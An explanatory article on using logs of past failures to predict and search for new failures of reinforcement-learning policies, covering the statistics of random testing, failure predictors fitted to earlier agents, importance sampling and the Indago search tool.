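# Predicting new failures of learned policies from records of past failures

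## What a failure log contains and what it is asked to predict

A learned policy is a rule for choosing actions that a computer program acquires from examples or by trial and error, rather than from a programmer. Learned policies drive simulated cars, balance walking robots and choose a language model's next word. All of them fail on some inputs. Developers usually record what happens while they train and test a policy, including its failures. Since at least 2018, researchers have fitted models to these records to predict where a policy will fail next. The predictions are accurate only to the extent that future failures resemble recorded ones.

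In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) trained a policy to drive a simulated car in DonkeyCar, a simulator that can build a different road for every drive. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and learns to favour actions that lead to higher rewards. The *policy* takes a small camera image and returns a steering angle and a throttle setting. The *agent* is the system that runs the policy. An *episode* is one run from a starting situation to success, failure or a time limit. In this case an episode is one drive, which succeeds if the car crosses the end line and fails if it leaves the road.

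The *configuration* is the group of settings that define an episode before it starts. For the car, it is the shape of the road, which Biagiola and Tonella write as twelve pairs of a command and a value. The sequence (S, 2), (DY, 15.2), (L, 3) produces two units of straight road and then a left bend three units long, with each unit turning by 15.2 degrees, or 45.6 degrees in all. A valid road must begin and end straight, must not cross itself, and must have at least three bends, one of them of 120 degrees or more. These rules exclude trivial and impossible roads, so that a crash points to a weakness in the policy.

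A *failure log* is a record of episodes, each with its configuration and a pass or fail label, and sometimes with every step of the episode. Biagiola and Tonella's car drove 11,274 training episodes. They discarded the first 30%, because a car that early in training fails on almost anything, and 194 failures remained. A *failure mode* is a group of failures that share a cause. If 150 of those 194 failures happened because the policy turns too late into tight left bends, they would form one mode. The log doesn't record causes, so someone has to work them out afterwards.

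### The cost of random testing

The obvious way to test the car is to generate random roads, run the policy on them and count the crashes, which requires no log. This is common practice and works well as long as crashes are frequent.

Suppose the policy fails with probability p in each episode, independently of other episodes. The chance that n episodes pass without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) for small p. If the car crashes on average once in 100,000 drives, a tester who runs 100,000 drives has a 37% chance of seeing no crashes. That chance falls to about 14% after 200,000 drives and to 5% after roughly 300,000. At thirty seconds a drive, 300,000 drives take 104 days on one machine, and the tester may then have a handful of crashes to study.

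The same formula also gives an upper bound on the failure rate after n clean episodes. The bound is the largest failure rate p that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), and because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, this is approximately 3/n. Lowering the bound tenfold therefore takes about ten times as many clean episodes. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reporting operations without complications. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives exact counts of 29, 299 and 2,995 clean trials to put the failure rate below 0.10, 0.01 and 0.001 with 95% confidence.

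Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, write that a tester needs at least 1/ε episodes to have any confidence that the failure rate is below ε. That is the right order of magnitude, though 95% confidence takes about three times as many. They also write that, for a failure rate p, the chance of having seen no failure after 2/p episodes is above 50%, but the limit they give, e^(−2), is about 14%. In their experiments, they trained simulated humanoids to stand without falling, and the median agent fell once in about 110,000 episodes. A tester would need more than 300,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing it fall once, which is more than the agent's whole training took.

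The same arithmetic applies to language models. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to AdvBench, a public set of 520 prompts that try to elicit harmful answers. If a model gives no harmful answer to any of them, its harm rate is below about 0.57%, with 95% confidence. That result is informative about whether the rate is as high as one in 100. It does little to distinguish a model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts from one that does so once in 2,000, because the worse model is 0.77 times as likely as the better one to produce it.

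Kaur's remedy is to choose tests that are more likely to expose an unsafe model. If a procedure makes an unsafe model fail nine times in ten and a safe model one time in ten, a single clean trial shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of nine. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean answers to shift them as far at the two rare rates just mentioned. The nine-in-ten and one-in-ten rates are illustrative, but a tester who knows which roads are likely to cause trouble for the car can likewise learn a good deal from a few drives.

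Past failures can supply that knowledge with little extra testing, because the policy has already produced them. Biagiola and Tonella assume that the roads on which weaker versions of the policy failed tend to resemble those on which the final version still fails. Uesato and colleagues make the same assumption for their failure predictor, a model that scores how likely a configuration is to make the policy fail. They concede that this is insufficient if the final agent's failure modes "look nothing like" the earlier ones.

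### Logs from training, testing and deployment

Training logs are the largest and require no extra runs, because the training program already handles every observation, action and reward and can store them with the configuration and the outcome. However, the policy changes throughout training and takes some random actions to explore, so a crash in the log may be due more to a random action than to the road. In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran the final policy on 5,162 roads from a DonkeyCar training log, and one label in ten changed. Some changed from failure to pass, and slightly more changed from pass to failure. A *stale label* is a logged label that no longer holds because the policy has since changed.

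In a testing log, every label comes from running one fixed policy. If the simulator behaves a little differently each time, testers can repeat an episode. Biagiola and Tonella drove each test road ten times and counted it as failing if the car left the road in more than half of the runs. For a language model, a testing log typically holds the prompt, the reply and a score for harmfulness. The score depends on the judge, and more of the same replies count as failures under a stricter scoring rule. Testing logs tend to contain few failures because the policy is fairly good by this stage, and they cover only the situations that the testers chose to run.

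In deployment, nobody sets the road, the weather or the behavior of other drivers, and the log's contents depend on what the operator's sensors record and what a regulator requires. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) used to require companies testing self-driving cars to report "disengagements", the moments when the autonomous mode switched off. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for its new rules, these reports covered every deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones, and the department dropped them because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Under the new requirement, a test driver's takeover counts when it responds to a malfunction that stops the system from driving reliably. A model fitted to the old reports would have learned, in part, to predict precautionary takeovers.

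Deployment logs can also cover many miles and still be too small to measure the rate of rare failures. Companies with California permits drove over 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to California DMV's *Autonomous vehicle permit holders in California logged more than 9 million test miles*. Uesato and colleagues imagine a company for which one at-fault accident outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving. Even if a single policy had driven all of California's test miles without an at-fault accident, the rule of three would only put its rate of such accidents below one in 3 million miles.

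### Prediction, search and risk estimation

Testers use a failure log to answer three different questions, and a good answer to one can be useless for the others.

*Will this configuration fail?* The tester already has a road in mind and wants a score for it before running a drive on it.

*Where are more failing configurations?* The tester wants to find new roads on which the car crashes, usually to study the crashes or retrain on them. Uesato and colleagues call this failure search and define success as finding one failure. If the tester knew every road's true failure probability, the quickest method under that definition would be to run the car repeatedly on the road most likely to cause a crash. That would find failures on only one road, so later work also measures how varied the failures are.

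*How often, or how badly, will the policy fail in use?* Uesato and colleagues call predicting how often a policy fails "risk estimation". It is harder because the estimate has to account for every kind of failure in proportion to how often it occurs. Random testing is slow at this too. On the humanoid, it took about 510,000 episodes to get within a factor of three of the true failure rate with 95% confidence. Search results can't be used directly as an estimate, because a search picks cases for being dangerous. If the car crashes on 12 of the 50 roads a search proposes, the failure rate in use is not 24%. To recover that rate, the tester would have to divide each result by how many times more often the search picks such a road than it would occur in ordinary use.

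A pass or fail label does not record how badly a policy failed. A car that drifts slightly off the road gets the same label as one that leaves it at full speed. Some logs include a finer measure, such as the car's greatest distance from the centre of the road, which lets a model learn from near misses as well as crashes.

### Three senses of "new"

Papers on this subject often report how many new failures a method found, and "new" can mean at least three things.

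A failure is *new in configuration* if its settings are not in the log. For example, if the car once crashed on a road with a left bend of 15.2 degrees per unit, a crash on the same road with the bend at 15.3 degrees is new. Xu and colleagues use a version of this test in which a failure is novel if its configuration, rounded to four decimal places, doesn't match any failing configuration in the log. A road logged as a pass can therefore still supply a novel failure. The test is easy to automate, but it is also easy to satisfy because a small change to one setting can be enough.

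A failure is *new in behaviour* if it unfolds in a way that no logged failure did. For example, if the car ran wide on a bend in every logged crash, a crash in which it weaves more and more widely on a straight until it leaves the road is new in behaviour. To detect such failures, researchers record the car's path, or its distance from the centre line at each step, and use a clustering algorithm to group failures with similar traces. The number of behaviours they count then depends on how many groups they allow.

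A failure is *new in cause* if the defect behind it caused none of the logged failures. Suppose that in every logged crash, the policy turned too late into a tight bend. On a new road, two stretches run close together, the camera sees both, and the policy crashes because it steers for the wrong one. The policy already had this defect, but no logged episode exposed it. Showing that a cause is new requires diagnosing the failure, for instance by changing one feature of the road at a time until the crash no longer happens.

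None of these guarantees the next. The late-turning defect could produce a crash that looks unlike any in the log, and a car that steers for the wrong stretch might run wide on a bend in a familiar way. Xu and colleagues call novelty of configuration and clusters of behaviour only "proxies for distinct faults and root causes". A developer who wants to know what else is wrong with the policy cares mostly about causes, so the relevant quantity is the missing mass of causes, the probability that the next failure has a cause not yet in the log.

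### Measuring a failure predictor's accuracy

A failure predictor gives each road a score, and the tester picks a threshold above which a road counts as a predicted failure. *Precision* is the share of predicted failures that really fail. *Recall* is the share of real failures that the predictor flags. Biagiola and Tonella's driving classifier had a precision of 25% and a recall of 12%. They accepted these low figures because the search needs only rough guidance, and the simulator checks the roads it proposes.

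Raising the threshold usually increases precision but lowers recall. To avoid depending on one threshold, researchers plot precision against recall at every threshold and report the area under the curve, or AUPRC. The main alternative, AUROC, is the area under a curve that plots recall against the share of passing roads wrongly flagged. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen failing road scores higher than a randomly chosen passing one.

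AUROC and AUPRC can give very different impressions of a predictor when failures are rare. If 100 of 10,000 roads fail, a predictor that flags 80 of the failing roads and 5% of the passing ones looks excellent on the ROC curve. But it also raises 495 false alarms, so its precision is only 14%, and the car would drive safely on most of the roads it flags. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, point out that random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5 whatever the failure rate, whereas its AUPRC equals the failure rate. An AUPRC of 0.30 is therefore no better than random scoring if 30% of roads fail, but much better if only 2% do.

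*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that the common claim that AUPRC is better whenever classes are unbalanced is wrong as a general rule. Correcting any ranking mistake improves AUROC by the same amount, while AUPRC improves more when the mistake is near the top of the list. AUPRC suits the testing of rare failures because testers run only the cases at the top of the list, and every false alarm there uses up a test.

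That emphasis can make predictions worse for rarer groups. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups, in which 5% and 1% of cases were positive, and repeatedly chose the change to the scores that most improved AUPRC. These changes favoured the group with the higher rate of positives, and in the more realistic of the two procedures, the ranking within the other group got worse. If the groups are types of road, each with its own failure mode, a predictor could improve its AUPRC by ranking the common crashes better while ranking the rare ones worse.

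## Learning a failure predictor from an agent's training history

A failure predictor has to be trained on examples of failure, but a good policy rarely fails. If a humanoid falls once in 110,000 episodes, collecting 100 falls takes about 11 million episodes, and a tester who could run that many would have little need for a predictor. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) calls this scarcity of failures the "curse of rarity". Passing cases can outnumber failures by more than a million to one, and it is hard to train a network on such imbalanced data to have both high precision and high recall.

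In 2018, Uesato and colleagues got around the shortage of failures by learning from earlier, weaker versions of the agent. Partway through training, a humanoid might fall once in 50 episodes, so 5,000 episodes of ordinary training would produce 100 falls. The tester uses these falls to learn where to test the final version first. Indago, the testing tool that Biagiola and Tonella later built for their simulated car, takes the same approach.

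The method came out of research on image classifiers. DeepMind (2019), which introduced it, reported that many classifiers look robust against weak attacks but get almost nothing right against stronger ones. It presented the work on agents, for which random testing is the weak attack, as an extension of that lesson.

### Fitting the predictor to weaker agents

Each training episode yields a configuration x, a description θ of the agent at that moment, and an outcome, which is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The description can be as simple as how far training had progressed and how much random noise the agent was adding to its actions. Uesato and colleagues train a neural network f(x, θ) on these records to output the probability of failure. To test the final agent, they set θ to that agent's values and vary only x.

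Including θ lets the network distinguish a hard configuration from a bad agent. Suppose the training program happened to generate a certain gentle road only in the first hour, when the car crashed on everything. Without θ, the network would learn that the road is dangerous. If other roads from the same hour also led to crashes, the network can use θ to link the crashes to the agent's inexperience instead.

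The data contain few or no failures from agents near the end of training, so the network's estimate of the final agent's failure rate could easily be wrong by a large factor. Uesato and colleagues use a simple example to show why this need not matter. Suppose the true failure probability is a product, f(x, θ) = g(x)h(θ), in which g depends only on the configuration and h only on the agent. If g is 0.5 for a road with tight bends and 0.005 for one with gentle bends, an early agent with h = 0.2 crashes on 10% of drives on the first road and 0.1% on the second. A final agent with h = 0.0002 crashes a thousand times less often on both, but it is still a hundred times as likely to crash on the first road as on the second.

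A predictor that learned only from the early agent would therefore overestimate every failure probability by a factor of a thousand but still get the ratios between them right. The tester needs only a correct ranking to find failures, and the ratios are enough to estimate the failure rate because the constant factor cancels out of the calculation. The tester therefore doesn't need to know how much the agent has improved since the logged failures, which they couldn't estimate from so few late failures.

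The example no longer holds if training improves the agent unevenly. If the car no longer crashes on tight bends but still crashes on some gentle roads, the predictor's ratios are wrong, and rescaling won't fix them.

### Searching for a failure

The search itself is short:

1. Draw n configurations from the distribution that the agent will face in ordinary use.
2. Score each one with f.
3. Run the agent on the configuration with the highest score.
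4. If the agent passes, start again with n fresh configurations.

This saves effort only if scoring a configuration takes very little computation compared with running an episode. Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022) state this condition in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*. They also explain that a tester doesn't search for the x with the highest possible score because maximising over a neural network's inputs is impractical and the network is only an approximation. The highest-scoring input may well be one on which the network is badly wrong. Drawing new random candidates also keeps the search from running the same road repeatedly.

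Even with a perfect predictor, searching n candidate configurations raises the failure rate at most n-fold, because the failure probability of the chosen configuration can't exceed the sum of the probabilities of all n. To raise an agent's failure rate from one fall in 110,000 episodes to one in 33, the tester has to score at least 3,300 starting poses for every episode run.

### Estimating the failure rate

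Uesato and colleagues estimate risk with *importance sampling*, the standard way to favour dangerous cases and then correct the estimate for that bias. They draw configurations from the ordinary distribution and accept each with probability f(x)^α, with α set between 0 and 1. The agent runs only on accepted configurations. Each failure counts as 1/f(x)^α failures, and the estimate is the total count divided by the number of configurations drawn, including the rejected ones.

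Suppose that 1% of roads have tight bends and that the car crashes once in 100 drives on these roads and once in a million drives on the others. The true failure rate is then about 1.01 in 10,000. If the predictor is exact and α = 1/2, the tester accepts one tight road in ten and one ordinary road in a thousand. Out of a million roads drawn, the tester therefore accepts about 1,000 tight roads and 990 ordinary ones. The car crashes on about ten of the tight roads, and each crash counts as ten because nine similar roads were rejected for each one driven. This gives an estimate of 100 crashes in a million roads, or 1 in 10,000. The estimate is about 1% too low because it misses crashes on ordinary roads, which would count as 1,000 each but almost never occur in a sample this small.

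The estimate is *unbiased* (right on average over many repetitions) however bad the predictor is, as long as w(x), the probability of accepting configuration x, is above zero wherever the agent can fail. If f*(x) is the true probability of failure at x, a drawn configuration contributes 1/w(x) with probability w(x)f*(x), which averages to f*(x).

A bad predictor shows up in the variance, which is how much the estimate would scatter over repetitions. The square of a configuration's contribution averages f*(x)/w(x). With m configurations drawn, the variance of the estimate is therefore close to E[f*/w]/m, where E is the average over the ordinary distribution. (The exact formula subtracts the squared failure rate, which is negligible when failures are rare.) Running N episodes takes about N/E[w] draws, so the variance for a budget of N episodes is roughly

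E[w] · E[f*/w] / N.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product E[w] · E[f*/w] is at least (E[√f*])², with equality only when w is proportional to f*/w. Then w² is proportional to f*, so the best acceptance probability is proportional to the square root of the failure probability. If the predictor is exact, α = 1/2 is therefore optimal. The level of f doesn't matter, because doubling every w doubles E[w] and halves E[f*/w], leaving their product unchanged.

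If every road carries some risk, testing roads in proportion to their danger, rather than to its square root, is no better than testing at random. Setting w = f* gives E[f*] · E[1], which is the plain failure rate, and random testing, where w = 1, gives the same value. In the example above, proportional sampling would send 99% of drives to tight roads, and a rare crash on an ordinary road would count as much as 10,000 crashes on tight ones. With α = 1/2, the drives divide about equally between the two types, and random testing needs about 26 times as many episodes to reach the same precision.

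Real predictors aren't exact, so the best α may not be 1/2. A smaller value keeps the sampling closer to random testing, which limits the damage from a wrong score but also reduces the gain from a right one.

### What the predictor saved

Uesato and colleagues tried both methods in two simulated domains. In the first, an agent drives a car in the racing simulator TORCS, the configuration is the shape of the track, and hitting a wall counts as a failure. In the second, the humanoid starts in a random standing pose and must stay upright. The table gives the median number of episodes to a first failure, and the number needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence.

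| Task | Random testing | With the predictor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving: first failure | 1,000 | 5 | 200 |
| Humanoid: first failure | 110,000 | 33 | 3,300 |
| Driving: failure rate | 11,000 | 750 | 15 |
| Humanoid: failure rate | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 |

A tester who would probably have declared the humanoid safe after 30,000 random episodes can use the predictor to find a fall within a few dozen. The predictor also makes estimating the failure rate more efficient, but the gain is far smaller. With random testing, estimating the humanoid's failure rate takes about five times as many episodes as finding one fall; with the predictor, it takes about 450 times as many. This is because a search can ignore the falls that the predictor ranks low, but an estimate has to account for them.

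Uesato and colleagues also used the estimates to choose the most reliable of 50 agents. For the same number of episodes, estimates guided by the predictor led to more reliable choices than random testing did. Random testing is poorly suited to comparing good agents because most of them show no failures. If all 50 failed once in 110,000 episodes on average and a tester ran each for 10,000 episodes, about 46 would show no failures. An agent ten times worse would still have a 40% chance of showing none, and the tester could not then tell it from the better agents.

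They also compared the predictor with *replay*, a simpler use of the log that runs the policy again on configurations already logged as failures. Replay is an obvious first check because it needs no model and, for a log like Biagiola and Tonella's, with 194 failures, takes only 194 drives. But it can only choose from a finite list, and training has been correcting the agent on those same cases. Once the agent handles all of them, replay will never find a failure. Vardhan and Sztipanovits report that this generally happens with a well-trained agent. A predictor can do better because it also scores unlogged configurations that are near the logged failures or share some feature with several of them.

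### Whether early failures resemble late ones

The method assumes that earlier agents fail in ways related to the final one. This is plausible because the final policy was trained from the earlier ones, with the same body or car and the same sensors, and a pose that is physically hard to hold is hard for all of them. The predictor also found falls faster than random testing did. It would not have done so if early falls had nothing to do with late ones.

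Those results show only that early and late agents share at least one failure mode. The final agent may also have others. Training removes as many of the logged failures as it can, but some failures may survive because the agent rarely or never encountered them. A log of training failures is therefore weighted towards problems that the agent no longer has.

Vardhan and Sztipanovits ran the first outside test of the method, with mixed results. They trained controllers to brake a simulated car in front of an obstacle. In one scenario only the car's initial speed varied, and in the other the road also had a patch with different friction. Averaged over 100 failures in each scenario, the predictor took 6 episodes to find a failure in the first, compared with 10,738 for random testing, and 36 in the second, compared with 22,252. But the predictor's quality varied a great deal between training runs.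 They attributed this to reinforcement learning not improving a policy steadily. An agent can get worse at something it did well earlier, so a later log is not always a better guide. They tried smaller policy updates to smooth the training, with little effect.

They also tried fitting a *mixture model*, a sum of bell-shaped distributions, directly to the logged failures and sampling new test cases from it. This took an average of 4 episodes per failure in the friction scenario but 3,991 in the simpler one, which was less than three times better than random testing. They think such a model does badly when the training failures lie far from the final agent's failures. Alternating between the predictor and the mixture model, and refitting the mixture whenever the predictor found a new failure, reduced the averages to 3 and 5. However, these spaces are easy to search. When only speed varies,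 there is little left to find once a method has found the failing speeds.

Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) provide more evidence in *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, which covers testing successive versions of a system. They trained an adversary to cause failures by choosing disturbances at each step, such as the movements of a pedestrian in front of a car, then measured how much of what it had learned about one version was useful against the next. In one experiment, the car's blind spot shrank from 30 degrees to 6 over ten versions. In others, the systems were about equally competent but behaved differently.

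Reusing earlier searches gave a better start in all four of Corso and Kochenderfer's experiments. This early advantage was smallest where the failure modes differed most, and where a system improved from version to version, it shrank as the system got better. But when they only fine-tuned the previous adversary, it ended up worse than one trained from scratch in three of the four experiments, perhaps partly because they adjusted only the last layer of the network. A method that combined all the old adversaries with a new one, and learned which to rely on in each situation, usually ended up better than training from scratch.

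*Intelligent Resilience Testing* relies on this assumption even more heavily, because it first fits its predictor to the test history of a different agent in the same environment. *BlinkMimic* (2026), which trains a simulated humanoid to copy recorded movements, relies on it less. According to its method section, failure statistics from training "measure something else" than the failures of the deployed policy, because the policy in training is noisy and its surroundings are randomised. BlinkMimic therefore regularly pauses training to run a smoothed copy of the current policy through its whole library of movements under deployment conditions. It directs 15% of practice to the places where that copy fails and uses training failures to help allocate the rest.

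This works well when a fast simulator can cover everything the policy will be asked to do. It doesn't replace learning from weaker agents when the final agent fails once in 110,000 episodes, because the regular check would usually find no failures.

### Safeguards against a wrong predictor

Uesato and colleagues propose two safeguards in case the final agent's failures don't resemble the earlier ones. One is to raise the predictor's scores for configurations far from its training data. The predictor's score for an unfamiliar road is unreliable, and a low one is dangerous because it keeps the road from being tested. Raising it sends some episodes to unfamiliar roads, which leaves fewer for familiar dangerous ones. The tester needs a measure of distance from the training data, and a road can look ordinary by that measure but still contain a feature that makes the policy fail.

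The other is to run random testing in parallel. If half of all episodes go to random configurations, the search takes at most about twice as many episodes as random testing alone, even if the predictor is worthless. If the predictor is good, the tester keeps at least half of the large gains in the table. Risk estimation has a similar guarantee. When half the sample comes from the ordinary distribution and the tester weights all the results by the combined distribution, no failure has a weight above two, so the variance is at most about double that of random testing.

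Random testing in parallel ensures that the predictor does little harm, and there's little reason not to use it. But it doesn't make the failures the predictor misses any easier to find, and the difficulty of finding rare failures by random testing was the reason for using a predictor in the first place. Suppose the humanoid has a failure mode that the predictor misses entirely and that causes one fall in 110,000 episodes. A tester who splits the budget evenly between the two methods needs about 660,000 episodes in total for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

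### Low variance as evidence of coverage

Uesato and colleagues also argue that their predictor did not miss much, because their risk estimates had low variance. If the predictor had overlooked an important group of failures, f* would be substantial and w tiny for that group. The ratio f*/w in the formula above would then be huge, which would drive up the variance.

The argument is correct for the true variance, but a tester normally has to estimate the variance from the same sample of episodes. If the predictor gives a group of failures very low scores, the sample will probably contain none of them. The huge values that would have revealed the problem are then missing, and the measured variance is small. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (Choi and Glynn, 2025) describes this situation. The sampler produces many failures with moderate weights and the results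 look stable, but the estimate is far too low because the sampler hasn't yet reached the most probable failures. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves that this can happen when a sampler misses one of two failure regions, and supports the proof with a numerical case.

Even with an unbiased estimator, a tester who runs the procedure only once, as is normal, will most likely get an estimate that is too low. This happens in every repetition where the sample contains no overlooked failure. In the few repetitions where it does contain one, that failure is weighted so heavily that the estimate is far too high, which brings the average up to the correct value.

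Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, had already shown that a small measured variance is necessary for an accurate estimate but not sufficient. They prove that for any tolerance there is a sample size at which the measured variance will probably fall below it, whatever the problem, even though some problems need far larger samples than others to give an accurate estimate. Their bound on that sample size is about 10^303 for a tolerance of 0.1, so the theorem matters in principle rather than in practice. In a more practical example, they used tosses of a fair coin to estimate a quantity for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, knowing that the true value was 1. The measured error stayed fairly small throughout a run of a million samples, but comparison with the true value showed that it was misleading.

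They suggest a different check, based on the heaviest sample's share of the total weight, but also give a counterexample to it. In the counterexample, one of N equally likely points carries about half of the probability that matters. Until the sampler lands on that point, all the observed weights are equal and the check is satisfied. A failure mode that the predictor misses is a point of this kind.

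A tester can better judge whether the predictor has missed failures when there is a separate measurement of the failure rate. Uesato and colleagues found their estimates accurate to within a factor of three by comparing them with a reference value for each agent's true rate. To the extent that such a reference comes from random testing, agreement with it is good evidence that the predictor covered most of that agent's failures, weighted by probability. It could still have missed some kinds of failure, since an estimate that omits a failure mode responsible for 5% of falls can be well within a factor of three. This evidence also applies only to agents whose failure rate somebody has already measured by slow random testing. For a new agent, the direct check is to run it on configurations that the predictor scores as safe. If those make up nearly all of ordinary use, showing with 95% confidence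 that the agent fails on fewer than one in 110,000 of them takes about 330,000 episodes without a failure.

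## Searching for new failing cases with a classifier fitted to the log

Uesato and colleagues' search picks the most dangerous-looking configuration from a random batch, so its result can be no better than the best one in that batch. Indago, Biagiola and Tonella's tool, starts with a single configuration and keeps changing it to raise its predicted chance of failure. This kind of *surrogate-guided search* uses a failure predictor that takes little compute (the surrogate) at every step, and the tester runs the real policy only on the final configuration.

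Biagiola and Tonella tested Indago on the simulated car described earlier and on two other tasks. In one, a humanoid starts in a slightly disturbed pose and must walk for 300 time steps without falling. In the other, a car must reach a given spot in a 20-spot car park, facing the right way, without hitting a parked car or running out of time.

### From the log to a predictor

Indago's classifier is trained on only the configuration and the pass or fail label of each training episode. Indago first drops the earliest episodes, in which the policy fails on almost anything. Dropping more episodes makes the remaining labels closer to the final policy's behaviour but leaves fewer failures to learn from. Biagiola and Tonella tried nine cut-offs between 5% and 80% of training. The best cut-off was 50% for parking, 30% for driving and 10% for the humanoid.

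Indago then gives the rare failures more weight. With N episodes in the log, each episode in a class of size n gets a weight of N/(2n). For driving, about 7,900 episodes remain, of which 194 are failures, so each failure has a weight of about 20 and each pass about 0.5. A mistake on one failure adds as much to the training loss as the same mistake on about 40 passes. Without the weights, a network could be right on more than 97% of the episodes by always predicting a pass, but it would not help a tester find failures.

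The classifier is a small neural network with one to four layers of 32 units. A larger network would be slower and more likely to overfit, because a configuration is only 24 or 47 numbers, the log holds at most about 10,000 examples, and the search calls the network many times. Unlike Uesato and colleagues' predictor, the classifier receives no description of the agent, so it can't learn that an old failure was due to the agent's inexperience. Dropping early episodes is the only protection against such failures.

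For each task, Biagiola and Tonella kept the network with the highest precision among those with a recall of at least 10%. Precision and recall were 24% and 17% in parking, 62% and 48% for the humanoid, and 25% and 12% in driving. These figures come from held-out episodes from the policy's training, some from very early on, so they don't directly measure how well the network predicts the final policy's failures.

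A predictor this weak can still guide a search. The search mostly compares a configuration with altered copies of itself, so the network only has to rank the more dangerous one higher often enough. Low recall is a more serious problem than false alarms, which can be ruled out by running the simulator. If the network gives a whole group of failures low scores, the search will tend to move away from them, and the tester won't learn from its output that they exist. Biagiola and Tonella accepted some of that risk when they favored precision over recall to find more failures per run.

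### Changing one parking configuration

A parking configuration has four settings: the target spot, the car's heading, the spots that other cars occupy, and the car's starting position. The heading runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is a full turn. Suppose the log shows that an early policy failed with target spot 20, heading 0.0, parked cars in spots 3, 5, 6, 8, 13 and 19, and the car starting at the centre of the car park. One of the parked cars is right beside the target, but the final policy has learned to park in this configuration, so replaying it would find no failure.

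Indago's simpler search, *hill climbing*, would treat this configuration as follows:

1. Compute how fast the network's failure score would change with a small change to each setting.
2. Pick the setting with the largest effect. Suppose this is the heading, and that increasing it raises the score.
3. Make several copies of the configuration with the heading increased by different random amounts, and reject any change that breaks the rules of the car park.
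4. Score the copies and keep the highest-scoring configuration, which may be the original.
5. Repeat until the time runs out.

If a heading of 0.5 scores best, the car starts facing away from the target. The policy has to turn the car around and fit it in beside the parked car, which it may never have learned to do. The tester then runs the policy to see whether it succeeds. Biagiola and Tonella allowed five seconds of search per configuration for parking and the humanoid, and thirty seconds for driving.

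Steps 1 and 2 are the *saliency-guided* part of the search. Without them, Indago picks a setting at random, and three in four changes would not affect the heading. The network's slope is reliable only for small changes, but Indago may turn the car by most of a circle in one step, so the search still has to score every copy.

The other search is a *genetic algorithm*, which works on a population of configurations. In each generation, it keeps the best configurations, selects high-scoring pairs as parents, swaps some of their settings to produce offspring, and changes the offspring as above. For example, if the second parent has target spot 15, heading 0.5 and cars in spots 1, 3 and 9, one child might combine the first parent's target with the second parent's heading, parked cars and starting position. The algorithm regularly replaces the worst members of the population with new ones to keep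 it from stagnating.

Both searches can start from random configurations or from logged failures. A logged failure is already valid and probably close to other dangerous configurations. But if a hill climber starts from a logged failure and finds nothing with a higher score, it returns that failure unchanged. Indago's counts include these repeats, and Xu and colleagues later criticised counting them.

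### How many failures the searches found

Each method proposed 100 configurations per task, and Biagiola and Tonella repeated the experiment ten times. The table gives the average number of configurations that made the final policy fail. "Sampling" is Uesato and colleagues' method, which scores random candidates and keeps the best. Here it uses Indago's classifier as the predictor and has the same time limit. All four Indago variants in the table use saliency.

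| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sampling | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Hill climbing from random configurations | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Hill climbing from logged failures | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Genetic algorithm from random configurations | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Genetic algorithm from logged failures | 27 | 4 | 42 |

The search's starting point made a large difference. In driving, the same genetic algorithm with the same classifier found 42 failures when it started from logged failures and 5 when it started from random roads, which was no better than sampling. Biagiola and Tonella made 60 comparisons of the number and variety of failures found. Starting from logged failures did significantly better in 21 of them, and starting at random did significantly better in none. A good part of Indago's advantage therefore comes from using logged failures as starting points,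 in addition to training the classifier on them.

Saliency also helped, mostly when combined with logged failures. Hill climbing from logged failures found 13 failures in parking and 11 in driving with saliency, compared with 5 and 4 when it changed settings at random.

The paper's main result is that Indago finds 50% more failures than sampling, based on hill climbing from logged failures, which found an average of 9 failures per task against 6 for sampling. The two methods tied in parking. Biagiola and Tonella attribute the difference between tasks to the kind of configuration. Parking has mostly discrete settings and few rules, so a computer can draw and score many random candidates in five seconds, and some will be dangerous. The humanoid has 47 continuous settings, which random draws cover thinly. Valid roads are hard to generate from scratch, so modifying one that already meets the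 rules is more efficient.

A search like this could also produce configurations that no policy could handle. To check, Biagiola and Tonella resumed training on the failures that each method had found. In every task, the policy learned to succeed on them, so the failures were weaknesses of the policy.

### Many failures or varied failures

A tester whose search finds 42 crashes wants to know how many distinct problems they represent. To address this, Biagiola and Tonella pooled the failing configurations from all methods and clustered them with k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of k centres. This measures *input diversity*, which corresponds roughly to new in configuration. They did the same with the paths of the cars and the height of the humanoid over time to measure *output diversity*, which corresponds roughly to new in behaviour.

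They report two measures for each. *Coverage* is the share of clusters in which a method found at least one failure. *Entropy* measures how evenly its failures are spread over the clusters. If a fraction ηᵢ of the failures falls in cluster i, and there are k clusters, normalised entropy is

−Σ ηᵢ log₂ ηᵢ / log₂ k.

Entropy is 0% when all failures are in one cluster and 100% when every cluster has the same number. Suppose there are four clusters and a method finds ten failures, all in two of them. Coverage is 50% however the failures are split between those two clusters, but entropy is 50% if they split five and five, and 23% if they split nine and one.

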